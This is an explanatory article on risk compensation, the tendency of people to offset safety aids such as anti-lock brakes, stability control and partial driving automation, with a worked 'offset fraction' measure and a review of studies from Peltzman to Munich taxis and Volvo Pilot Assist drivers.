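# Risk compensation when AI monitors or assistants are added to critical systems

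## What risk compensation is and how its size is calculated

Risk compensation happens when people act less cautiously because something has lowered their risk, which offsets some of the safety gained. For example, a driver with studded tyres may take an icy bend a little faster. Rumar and colleagues measured this on a Swedish road in the 1970s without the drivers' knowledge. Evans's 1991 survey, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, reports that cars with studded tyres did take the curve faster, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip, so the drivers kept part of the added safety.

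Most of the research on risk compensation is about road safety, but the same effect can occur in any dangerous work that receives a new aid, which is now often an AI system. An AI assistant does part of the operator's task or advises on it, for example by steering a car or marking a suspicious patch on a scan. An AI monitor watches the operator, the process or another AI system, and warns or intervenes. Either kind may make the work safer, but it may also lead a driver to look away from the road or a manager to schedule fewer people.

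The direct effect of an aid is how much it would reduce risk if everyone behaved as before. Net risk is the risk that remains after people and organisations have adjusted to the aid. They can adjust by narrowing their safety margin or increasing their exposure. The safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where harm begins. Exposure is the amount of the risky activity they do, measured in miles, examinations, tasks or hours.

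### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and dual braking systems in new cars. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman examined how these rules had affected the death rate. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes his method. Using American accident data from 1947 to 1972, he projected the later death rate from the years before the rules and compared it with the actual rate. His model allowed for income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and the cost of accidents. The result he trusted most was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that fewer of the dead were drivers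 and more were pedestrians, and that accidents that only damaged property increased.

Peltzman's explanation treats "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, recklessness) as something drivers buy, and the risk of death as its price. A safety device lowers that price. Drivers who kept driving as before would get the whole safety benefit, but people generally buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper, so they speed up a little and end up somewhere between the old risk and the risk the engineers promised. The same reasoning fits a company that adds safeguards to an AI model and then releases a more powerful one. Vrolix stresses that the theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size, which readers of Peltzman often miss. A driver who compensates will in most cases still be safer than before. Peltzman's finding that compensation cancelled the entire benefit came from his statistics and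 is only as reliable as they are.

Peltzman's statistics have not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticised his assumptions, model and data. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in cars that met the federal standards. Those cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of the shift towards pedestrian deaths that Peltzman described. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, kept Peltzman's general method, extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as vehicle weight and the share of rural driving. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but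 far too few to cancel the lives saved inside the cars. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* also points out that pedestrians ought to become more careful if drivers become more reckless, a response that Peltzman's theory leaves out.

Peltzman no longer defends the number. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the seat-belt study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size, which seems a fair description of the economists' eventual position. Even the monograph he published in the same year as the paper, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), was milder than its reputation. It described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

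Despite the criticism of the 1975 result, the question it raised about who is harmed is still worth asking. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin estimated a 23% fall in casualties among car drivers when Britain made front seat belts compulsory in 1983, along with rises of 7.8% in pedestrian deaths and 13.4% in cyclist deaths. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes, but a study that counted only people inside the car could not have detected those rises.

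### Wilde's thermostat

Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. Under risk homeostasis, people adjust their behavior until risk returns to that level.

The entry on the theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains it with a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they feel with the risk they accept and drive more or less carefully to close any gap, much as a heating system works to bring a room to the set temperature. Insulating the walls changes how hard the boiler has to work but not the temperature. On this view, better brakes and wider roads are like insulation, and accidents fall lastingly only when people accept less risk. The entry recommends rewarding accident-free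 work to bring this about.

Supporters of the thermostat theory, in which people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a target level, often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier rates over about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger. It is weaker evidence that they have a target level of risk, because frightened drivers without one would also have returned to their old habits as the new side of the road became familiar.

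Three objections have weakened the theory of risk homeostasis the most. The mildest comes from Adams, who calls the theory "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation* because nobody can measure a target level of risk and no single index covers every kind of accident loss. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, ask what mechanism could produce homeostasis. For a national accident rate to stay constant, millions of drivers would have to learn the rate and somehow adjust to it together. They also object that American road deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and kept falling afterwards.

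Evans argues against Wilde's theory by comparing death rates. Deaths per mile were over 800% higher on one class of rural American road than on urban motorways, and over 900% higher across the whole country in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, not per mile, but no plausible conversion between the two closes gaps that large. A defender could say that motorists today *feel* about as safe as motorists did in 1920. Evans allows that this may be so, but the theory would then imply nothing about accidents, which it was meant to explain.

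So compensation is real, but it does not always return risk to its old level. It may still cancel the whole benefit in a particular workplace, so somebody has to measure it there.

### When people compensate

In a lecture at an injury-prevention conference, Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" their extra safety. He also gave four conditions for it, which Vrolix describes.

Hedlund's rule of thumb is to expect no compensation unless four conditions are met. First, the person has to notice the aid. Hardly any drivers know that car doors contain steel beams to protect occupants in a side impact, so hardly any can respond to them. Evans found no case in which a safety change invisible to road users had produced a measurable response. Second, the aid has to affect the person, by making the task easier, more comfortable or seemingly less dangerous. Third, the person needs a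 reason to change, such as saving time, earning money or escaping boredom. Fourth, the person must be free to change. Drivers set their own pace within loosely enforced laws, but an operator on a line with a fixed speed may not have that freedom. The conditions apply to managers as well as operators, and a manager who reads the accuracy figures for an AI monitor may notice a safety margin that the people on shift do not.

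O'Neill and Williams observe that drivers notice better brakes or headlights at every bend and may well go faster because of them, whereas an airbag does nothing they can perceive until a crash. Evans similarly concludes that drivers tend to change their behaviour in response to devices that make a crash less likely, but mostly not in response to devices that only make a crash less deadly. He estimates that the behavioural response to compulsory seat belts could do anything from reducing their benefit by a tenth to increasing it by a fifth. An increase may occur because buckling up reminds people that crashes happen.

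ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, however, describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which people who habitually didn't wear seat belts wore them at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without the belt. Both findings can be true, because habitual non-users are unusual and a change in following distance may be too small to affect a country's death count noticeably. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that any device is exempt from risk compensation.

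### Compensation and its neighbours

Risk can rise after an aid is added for reasons that have little to do with compensation. This could happen, for example, in a control room that has just received an AI monitor that flags faults in a chemical process.

Operators compensate when they run the process faster because they expect the monitor to catch any trouble, trading some safety for output. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that usually works. Operators may keep the old pace but look at the gauges less and less because the monitor is nearly always right, and this can happen without anybody intending it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an operator may trust a monitor that indicates normal operation even though a gauge shows the pressure climbing. Deskilling takes longer,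 because it is only after a few years with the monitor that operators can no longer find a fault unaided, and nobody learns this until the monitor breaks down.

Moral hazard is an economic term for a problem between two parties. Vrolix explains it through insurance, where the insurer cannot see how careful the customer is, and the customer takes less care because the insurer covers part of the loss. For example, a plant owner might skimp on maintenance because the insurer will pay. Risk compensation does not require a second party, so even an uninsured rock climber can compensate for a better rope by taking more risks.

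The cause matters because each one has a different remedy. To counter risk compensation, a company can hold the operating limit fixed or stop paying for speed. Neither measure helps with complacency or automation bias. For complacency, occasionally planting faults may keep people checking. For automation bias, it may help to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Deskilling calls for regular practice without the aid. The remedy for moral hazard is to leave part of the loss with the party that controls the precautions, or to let the insurer inspect them.

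An outside observer can't tell whether an operator skipped a check to finish early, which is compensation, or out of inattention, which is complacency. Evans therefore dislikes the phrase "risk compensation", because it builds an explanation into the name of the observation. He prefers the neutral "human behavior feedback" and recommends measuring first and explaining afterwards.

### The offset fraction

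The measure itself is simple. The offset fraction is the share of the direct effect that changed behaviour takes away:

offset fraction = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ direct reduction)

Suppose a type of work causes 100 accidents per million hours. Tests indicate that a new aid should cut this to 60 if nobody changes how they work, so the direct reduction is 40. After the aid has been in use for a while, the rate is 80, so the observed reduction is 20. The offset fraction is 1 − 20/40, or one half. The aid has made the work safer, but by only half as much as the tests indicated.

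Other outcomes for the same aid would give these values:

| Accidents per million hours with the aid | Observed reduction | Offset fraction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.25 | people also became more careful |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | behaviour took nothing away |
| 80 | 20 | 0.5 | half the benefit lost |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | all of it lost |
| 110 | −10 | 1.25 | the aid made things worse |

Evans uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the change expected on engineering grounds. His *f* is the offset fraction with the sign reversed. In Peltzman's theory, the offset fraction usually lies between 0 and 1. In Wilde's, it is always 1 once people have had time to adjust. The cases Evans collected range from below 0 to above 1.

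One of them, by Evans and Herman, has numbers clear enough to use in the formula. Drivers pulled out across the path of an oncoming car on a private road, sometimes with full acceleration and sometimes in the same car with its acceleration restricted. Full acceleration gave them 0.50 seconds of extra margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they gave back about three quarters of the margin (0.37 ÷ 0.50 = 0.74). This offset is in seconds and does not convert directly into collisions, because the last tenth of a second before an impact matters much more than the first.

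Herms's study of painted pedestrian crossings is at the far end of the range. Over five years, cars hit 177 people in 400 marked crossings and 31 people in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the casualty rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior didn't justify.

### Per task, per hour, per person

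Herms's two ratios, nearly six to one in raw counts and about two to one per pedestrian, come from the same accidents at the same crossings. They differ only in the denominator, and that choice can determine whether a safety measure is judged a success or a failure.

Suppose an aid halves the risk of each task, from 100 accidents per million tasks to 50. Because the work is now safer and quicker, the company doubles the number of tasks from one million to two million a year, so it still has 100 accidents a year. The offset fraction is 0 if risk is measured per task and 1 if it is measured by total accidents. Both figures are correct. The first matters to a patient about to undergo one examination, and the second matters to the staff of an accident ward. The company also produces twice as much with the same number of accidents, which may be well worth having but is not a gain in safety.

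The ILO Encyclopaedia entry gives the example of an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. If smokers respond by smoking twice as many, the death rate per smoker stays the same even though the death rate per cigarette has halved. If non-smokers also start smoking because the cigarette is safer, deaths in the population rise.

The result also depends on whether risk is measured by distance or by time. Risk per hour of driving equals risk per mile multiplied by miles per hour, so drivers who use a safer road to go faster can lower their risk per mile while their risk per hour stays the same. Much of the dispute over risk homeostasis was about which measure to use. By Wilde's figures, which O'Neill and Williams quote, American deaths per kilometre fell about ninefold between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per head showed no clear trend. Wilde took the lack of a trend in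 deaths per head as support for homeostasis. His critics saw the ninefold fall as the achievement and attributed the lack of a trend in deaths per head mostly to Americans buying cars and driving them further.

### What each kind of study can show

Random assignment of the aid is the most reliable way to measure the observed reduction, because the people with the aid and the people without it should then be alike in everything else. Researchers did this with anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis. In Finland, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, Kallberg's study put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not appear to fall. Such a trial measures the net effect of the posts as drivers actually used them, but the formula also needs the direct reduction,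 which has to come from another source. This is easier to estimate for software than for reflector posts, since engineers can run an AI monitor silently on past cases and count what it would have caught. Using that count as the direct reduction assumes that somebody would have acted on every warning.

Removing a safety aid can also test for risk compensation. Several American states repealed their motorcycle-helmet laws. If riders had been fully offsetting the helmet's protection by riding more dangerously, they should have ridden more carefully without it, and deaths should hardly have changed. Evans reports that deaths rose by about as much as the loss of helmets implied, which suggests there was little compensation. In skilled tasks, operators who perform worse after an aid is removed than they did before it was introduced have probably lost skill.

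Measuring behaviour directly, through speed, following distance or gaze direction, is quick and detects small changes. Drivers in New South Wales went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. This figure doesn't show the net effect on risk, because a wider lane also leaves more room for error. The studded-tyre drivers were safer even though they drove faster. Researchers need a separate model to estimate how a change in behaviour affects the number of accidents.

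Accident counts measure harm directly, but they also reflect other changes that affected risk at the same time. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, complains that it is often hard to establish what else relevant to risk changed after, say, a seat-belt law. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, make harsher criticisms of most of the field. Police data record only crashes, so researchers who use them never see the trips on which an aid prevented one. Drivers on a test track or in a simulator can't be hurt or lose money, so they aren't tempted to trade safety for speed. Volunteers who agree to cameras in their cars are not typical drivers, and may behave better when they know someone is watching. Maheshri and Winston have more faith in totals for whole regions when something close to a natural experiment separates the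 regions, but such data can answer only a few questions.

They regard these flaws as fatal, which seems too strong when the purpose is only to calculate an offset. Estimating the direct effect requires keeping behaviour from changing, so a test track without real danger is a reasonable place to do it, but it is a mistake to treat the track result as the net result.

Guessing the direct effect is therefore the most common way to get an offset wrong. In the worked example, the engineers expected a reduction of 40 and the company saw 20. If the tests had overstated the aid's benefit and the true direct reduction was 25, the offset is 0.2 rather than 0.5. If the true direct reduction was 20, nobody compensated, and the shortfall that looked like recklessness was an error in the engineers' forecast. Evans's near-zero figure for seat belts relies on an expected saving that accounts for how many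 people began wearing belts and who they were.

A different error occurs when users chose the aid themselves. Drivers with a competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America have more crashes on ordinary roads than comparable drivers without one. Their extra skill may have made them bold, or bold people may be more likely to apply for racing licences and would have crashed even more without the training. Self-selection can also make an aid look better than it is. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) cite a study from early in the Covid pandemic in which people who wore masks outdoors, where they weren't required, also kept a greater distance from others. They interpret this as one safe habit leading to another, which would mean a negative offset, but it could equally be that cautious people did both.

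Finally, accidents may be too rare to give a precise estimate. Suppose that, in the worked example, one group puts in a million hours with the aid and has 80 accidents, while another puts in a million hours without it and has 100. Even if the engineers knew the direct reduction of 40 exactly, chance variation in these counts would give the offset fraction a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.2. That range includes no compensation, complete compensation and a net increase in accidents. Narrowing it to 0.5 ± 0.2 would take about eleven million hours in each group.

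## Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis and in ordinary cars

In the 1980s two German researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, combined several of these methods in one project. They gave some Munich taxi drivers cars with anti-lock brakes and others cars without, recorded how they drove and counted their accidents. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had just as many accidents as those without. This result isn't enough to prove that drivers can cancel the whole benefit of a safety device, though people often cite it as proof.

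### What the brakes do

In an emergency most drivers press the brake pedal too hard, so the wheels lock and the car slides. A car can't steer when its front wheels are locked, and it may spin when its rear wheels are. An anti-lock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, releases the brake on that wheel for an instant and then reapplies it, many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing firmly, and can steer around an obstacle while braking.

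The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested anti-lock brakes on a track in Ohio between 1988 and 1991, with the system switched on and then off in each vehicle. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarises the results. No vehicle swung sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel anti-lock brakes working. With the system off, vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on a very slippery wet sealant. Anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on ordinary wet roads. They lengthened stopping distances by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels plough up a bank of stones that helps to stop the car.

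Engineers therefore expected fewer crashes. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* cites a forecast that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. The forecast was based on the crash records of German cars without the brakes. It is the closest estimate of the direct effect for the Munich experiment, but only a rough one, because it covers severe crashes and most taxi accidents are minor.

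### The Munich experiment

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk homeostasis theory's prediction that anti-lock brakes should not reduce accidents in the long run because they do not change how much risk drivers accept. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without the brakes and collected accident data for 1981 to 1983.

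Wilde's book *Target Risk* gives a detailed account of the study, which tested his own theory. The company's taxis had 747 accidents over the three years. The rate was slightly higher in the cabs with anti-lock brakes, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Those cabs had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and clearly more that were someone else's fault.

The researchers studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. They hid accelerometers in ten cabs with anti-lock brakes and ten without, and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Very hard braking was more common in the cabs with anti-lock brakes. Trained observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips along an 18 km route, without knowing which brakes each cab had. They rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as taking bends more sharply, keeping to their lane less accurately, merging less smoothly and getting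 into more near-conflicts with other traffic. Those drivers were also faster at one of the four points where the observers noted speed.

The observers' ratings are the strongest evidence of compensation in the project, because neither the drivers nor the observers had a reason to produce the difference. The accelerometer result is weaker because a car whose wheels keep turning can slow down harder than one that is sliding. Some of the extra hard braking may therefore result from the system working as designed. Researchers in Oslo also reported, in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely.

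Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers offset the safety gain from anti-lock brakes. One was overestimating the car's safety in certain conditions. Another was driving inattentively because the car felt safer, which is closer to complacency than to deliberately trading safety for speed.

The company then made drivers pay part of the repair bill after an accident and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. According to Wilde, the accident rate fell sharply in the following year, while cabs with and without anti-lock brakes still had similar rates. He takes this as evidence that giving drivers a reason to be careful reduces accidents even though better brakes don't. He may well be right, but the company applied both measures to all drivers at once, so there was no comparison group. Some of the fall may also reflect underreporting, because drivers who had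 to pay for repairs had a reason not to report minor damage.

### What equal accident counts can show

Accident rates would be equal if drivers fully compensated for anti-lock brakes, but also if the brakes prevented very few taxi accidents even without compensation. City taxis do much of their driving on dry streets at modest speeds, where anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances only slightly in the track tests. Many taxi accidents involve no emergency braking.

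The brakes may also cause some accidents without any change in how people drive, because a car that stops sooner on a wet road is easier for the car behind to hit. Evans found in five American states that, on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind, although the second figure has a wide margin of error. The Munich cabs' surplus of accidents that were somebody else's fault fits this explanation, but it also fits drivers braking late and hard because they trust the brakes. The accident counts can't separate the two explanations.

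The sample was also too small to estimate the offset precisely. If the two groups had driven the same amount and had half of the 747 accidents each, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 13% reduction in accidents to a 15% increase. If the true direct effect was a 12.5% reduction, the middle of the German forecast, the offset fraction would be 1, with an interval from about −0.1 to 2.2. That interval includes both no compensation and compensation that more than cancelled the benefit. Even if no driver had compensated, an experiment of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 12.5% reduction. An 80% chance would have required about 1,800 accidents.

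Counting accidents also gives minor and severe accidents the same weight. Evans interprets the Munich results as showing that the brakes reduced harm overall, because the accidents they seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent. Wilde reports that severity did not differ between the two kinds of cab. If Evans is right, the offset was below 1 when measured in harm, even though it was about 1 when measured in accidents.

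So the Munich experiment shows that drivers changed their behaviour, and it gives no usable estimate of how much safety that cost.

### Crash records of ordinary cars

National crash records provide a large enough sample. In American data from 1989 to 1993, anti-lock brakes were associated with 24% fewer fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains and animals. But they were also associated with 28% more fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road, which nearly cancelled those gains. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, separately found the same 28% increase.

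Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. They compared crashes that the brakes might affect with crashes that they could not, such as being hit while standing still. For passenger cars with four-wheel systems they estimated these changes:

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +13% |
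| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% |
| The same, on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −37% |

The 6% fall in all crashes is statistically significant, but the overall fall in fatal crashes is not. Anti-lock brakes are best at preventing collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads, much as the track tests suggested, but worst at preventing run-off-road crashes on those roads, contrary to the tests.

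Compensation could explain the run-off-road crashes if drivers entered wet bends too fast. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues tested this in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (2001). They measured the speed of passing cars at several sites in Ohio with a laser gun, filmed their number plates and looked up which cars had anti-lock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed between cars with and without them, on wet or dry roads, and concluded that compensation did not explain the extra crashes.

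That conclusion is too strong. Cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly higher average speeds at every site, though the differences were not significant. The team measured only speed, and only in daylight, so it would have missed closer following or later braking. It also cites a closed-course experiment in which people who had heard about the benefits of the brakes and practised with them drove faster and braked later than a control group with ordinary brakes.

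Misuse is a rival explanation. Drivers of older cars had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which defeats an anti-lock system, and some lifted their foot in alarm when the pedal began to vibrate. Others may have swerved sharply in panic, which does little when the wheels are locked but can send a car with anti-lock brakes off the road. In NHTSA's track and simulator studies, drivers did sometimes steer too much in an emergency, but few left the road as a result.

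The timing somewhat favours misuse as the explanation. Public campaigns from 1995 taught drivers to keep pressing the pedal, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% to 9%. If growing trust in the brakes had been the main cause, the increase should have lasted or grown as drivers got used to them. In a British survey by the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without them, but there was no gap among those who knew most about the system. Older drivers had more accidents with the brakes even when they were well informed, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the accidents. Kahane and Dang write that they are "still unable to provide a convincing explanation".

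The direct effect of anti-lock brakes for ordinary drivers excludes the benefit lost when they pump the pedal out of habit, because that behavior has not changed. NHTSA's expert test drivers did not lose this benefit, so the track results are too optimistic a baseline. Comparing the American results with the German forecast of 10 to 15% gives an apparent offset of about 0.9 for fatal crashes and 0.4 to 0.6 for all crashes. Neither figure is a valid offset fraction, because the forecast covered severe crashes in another country and the shortfall includes both misuse and compensation.

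Crash records have two further limitations. One is self-selection, which Hoy (2023) analyses separately from the change in how buyers drive. Evans, who worked for General Motors, reduced this problem by studying seven of the company's models that did not offer anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for the 1992 cars than for the 1991 cars. The ratio also fell by 10% between the same model years for other models, whose brakes had not changed in this way. Correcting for that left an 18% reduction linked to anti-lock brakes. Across five states, the corrected reduction was 10%.

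Evans's ratio could also miss a general increase in speed. If drivers with anti-lock brakes went a little faster in all weather, their wet-road and dry-road crashes could rise in the same proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged. Kahane and Dang's comparison with cars hit while standing still is less prone to this problem, because a driver's usual speed has little to do with being hit at a red light.

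### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control builds on anti-lock brakes. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and when these differ, the system brakes individual wheels to correct the car's path. It helps most on bends and slippery roads, where a driver could easily cancel the benefit by going faster.

Drivers did not cancel out all of the safety benefit of stability control by driving less carefully. In crash data from 1997 to 2004, NHTSA found that the system reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in passenger cars and by 70% in light trucks and vans. Kahane and Dang combined the car figure with the 9% increase in these crashes from anti-lock brakes and estimated that a car with both systems has 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither.

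These results set an upper limit on the offset fraction, even though nobody measured the direct effect. No device can prevent more than 100% of a type of crash. If light trucks had 70% fewer crashes of that type, changes in driver behaviour can have cancelled at most 30 percentage points of the benefit, so the offset fraction was no higher than 0.3. For cars the limit is 0.64. Drivers might have compensated in ways that caused other kinds of crash, but fatal crashes of all kinds also fell, by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks. Those figures give limits of 0.86 and 0.72, both below the complete offset that risk homeostasis predicts. All these limits are only as reliable as the crash estimates, which Kahane and Dang describe as somewhat early.

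Stability control may have had different results from anti-lock brakes partly because drivers hardly notice it. NHTSA says that a driver is often unaware that stability control has activated, whereas an anti-lock system makes the pedal shake. This fits Hedlund's first condition for compensation, that people notice the aid. The success of stability control is therefore weak evidence about aids that are obvious to their users, as most AI assistants are.

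### The standard for AI aids

Despite its weaknesses, the Munich project is the model for a trial of an AI aid, because it used random assignment and recorded both driving behaviour and accidents. The American researchers had thirteen years of national crash data but could not explain the run-off-road crashes, because the records don't show how people were driving beforehand. The Ohio team recorded speeds but could not link them to accidents.

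A new trial should record behaviour and accidents over the same period, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl did not do, and should separately measure the direct effect, which is the reduction in accidents if nobody changed their behaviour. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a direct effect of 40%, the trial needs only about 130 accidents in total, compared with 1,800 for an effect of 12.5%. Measuring how much of the effect people offset by changing their behaviour takes considerably more accidents.

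## Cars that steer and hold their speed

Many new cars have two kinds of driving aid. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring handle speed and steering for miles at a time, so drivers notice them far more than automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is about to happen. Researchers have crash records for both kinds, and they have also filmed drivers getting used to the continuous aids.

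### What the systems do

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chooses, slows the car when its sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is too close, and speeds up again when the road clears. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Carmakers combine the two as partial automation, which Tesla sells as Autopilot, General Motors as Super Cruise, Nissan as ProPILOT Assist and Volvo as Pilot Assist. More than half of new models offered partial automation in 2023.

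Partial automation is an AI assistant because it does part of the driver's work. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, because it can't handle many ordinary situations.

Automatic emergency braking is an AI monitor that detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and brakes automatically to prevent the crash or make it less severe. Lane departure prevention similarly steers the car back only when it drifts out of its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has done much of the research on all these systems. According to IIHS (2024), most people who use the emergency features leave them on all the time, but most drivers switch on partial automation only occasionally.

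### Speed and following distance

For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 drivers from the Boston area a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. The drivers sped in 77% of cases when they controlled the speed themselves, 95% with adaptive cruise control, and 96% with lane centring added. When they sped, they also went slightly faster with the systems on. The difference was largest where the limit was 55 mph. Speeders there averaged about 8 mph over the limit, and the systems added a little more than 1 mph.

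People often quote this study as showing that adaptive cruise control raises the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. The figure comes from IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), a news release about the same drivers. The researchers put the extra speed into a standard formula that relates speed to fatal crashes. They did not study any crashes or include the system's other effects. A figure of this size is plausible, because in the best-known such formula fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, so going from 63 to 64 mph adds 6 or 7%.

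Some of the extra speeding may come from how cruise control works, rather than from drivers feeling safe enough to trade some safety for time. Someone who likes to do 57 mph in a 55 zone will sometimes drop below the limit when working the pedal themselves, but cruise control holds the car above it. In both test cars, a touch of a button also changed the set speed by 5 mph, which IIHS thinks may partly explain why drivers went further over the limit.

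Two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked at how long drivers stay above the speed limit. Haus, Gershon and colleagues, in *Characterizing driver speeding behavior when using partial-automation in real-world driving*, counted spells of at least three seconds at 5 mph or more over the limit and sorted them by length and speed. Long, fast spells were more common with partial automation, but drivers exceeded the limit by less during them than during similar spells in manual driving. Medium-length, fast spells were more common in manual driving. Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, followed 24 drivers for a month each, over about 38,000 miles in total, in Teslas with Autopilot or Cadillacs with Super Cruise. Spells of speeding lasted significantly longer with partial automation in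 both cars, and drivers exceeded the limit by slightly more.

So drivers who use these systems spend more time over the speed limit, probably by a small margin. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) cites simulator and road studies in which drivers with adaptive cruise control also left longer gaps, tailgated less, braked hard less often and changed lanes less. The car keeps the gap, and its default setting is longer than the gap most people leave.

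The longer gap could easily matter more than the extra speed in a rear-end crash. If the system leaves half a second more than the driver would, the gap at 63 mph is about 14 metres longer, while going 1 mph faster lengthens the stopping distance by only about 2 metres. But a longer gap doesn't help a driver who runs off the road, and higher speed makes every kind of crash worse, so the speed figures alone aren't enough to work out the net effect.

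### Distraction in 29 Volvos

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied whether drivers pay less attention once the car is steering. They lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks and told them to drive it as they would their own car. Analysts watched video of 139 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads, and recorded when drivers were using a phone or the car's screen and controls, eating, grooming, reading or handling other objects.

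Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these distractions.

| Group and period | Driving manually | With Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
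| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the results as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups, which is true only of the last two weeks. In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with the system on than when driving manually, although most of those differences were not statistically significant. Drivers in these groups seem to have watched the new system carefully at first and then stopped.

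The last column is a reason for caution. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, so a single long distraction could have changed the figure considerably. Group C has far more data, and its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. Even in Group C, the overall increase over manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

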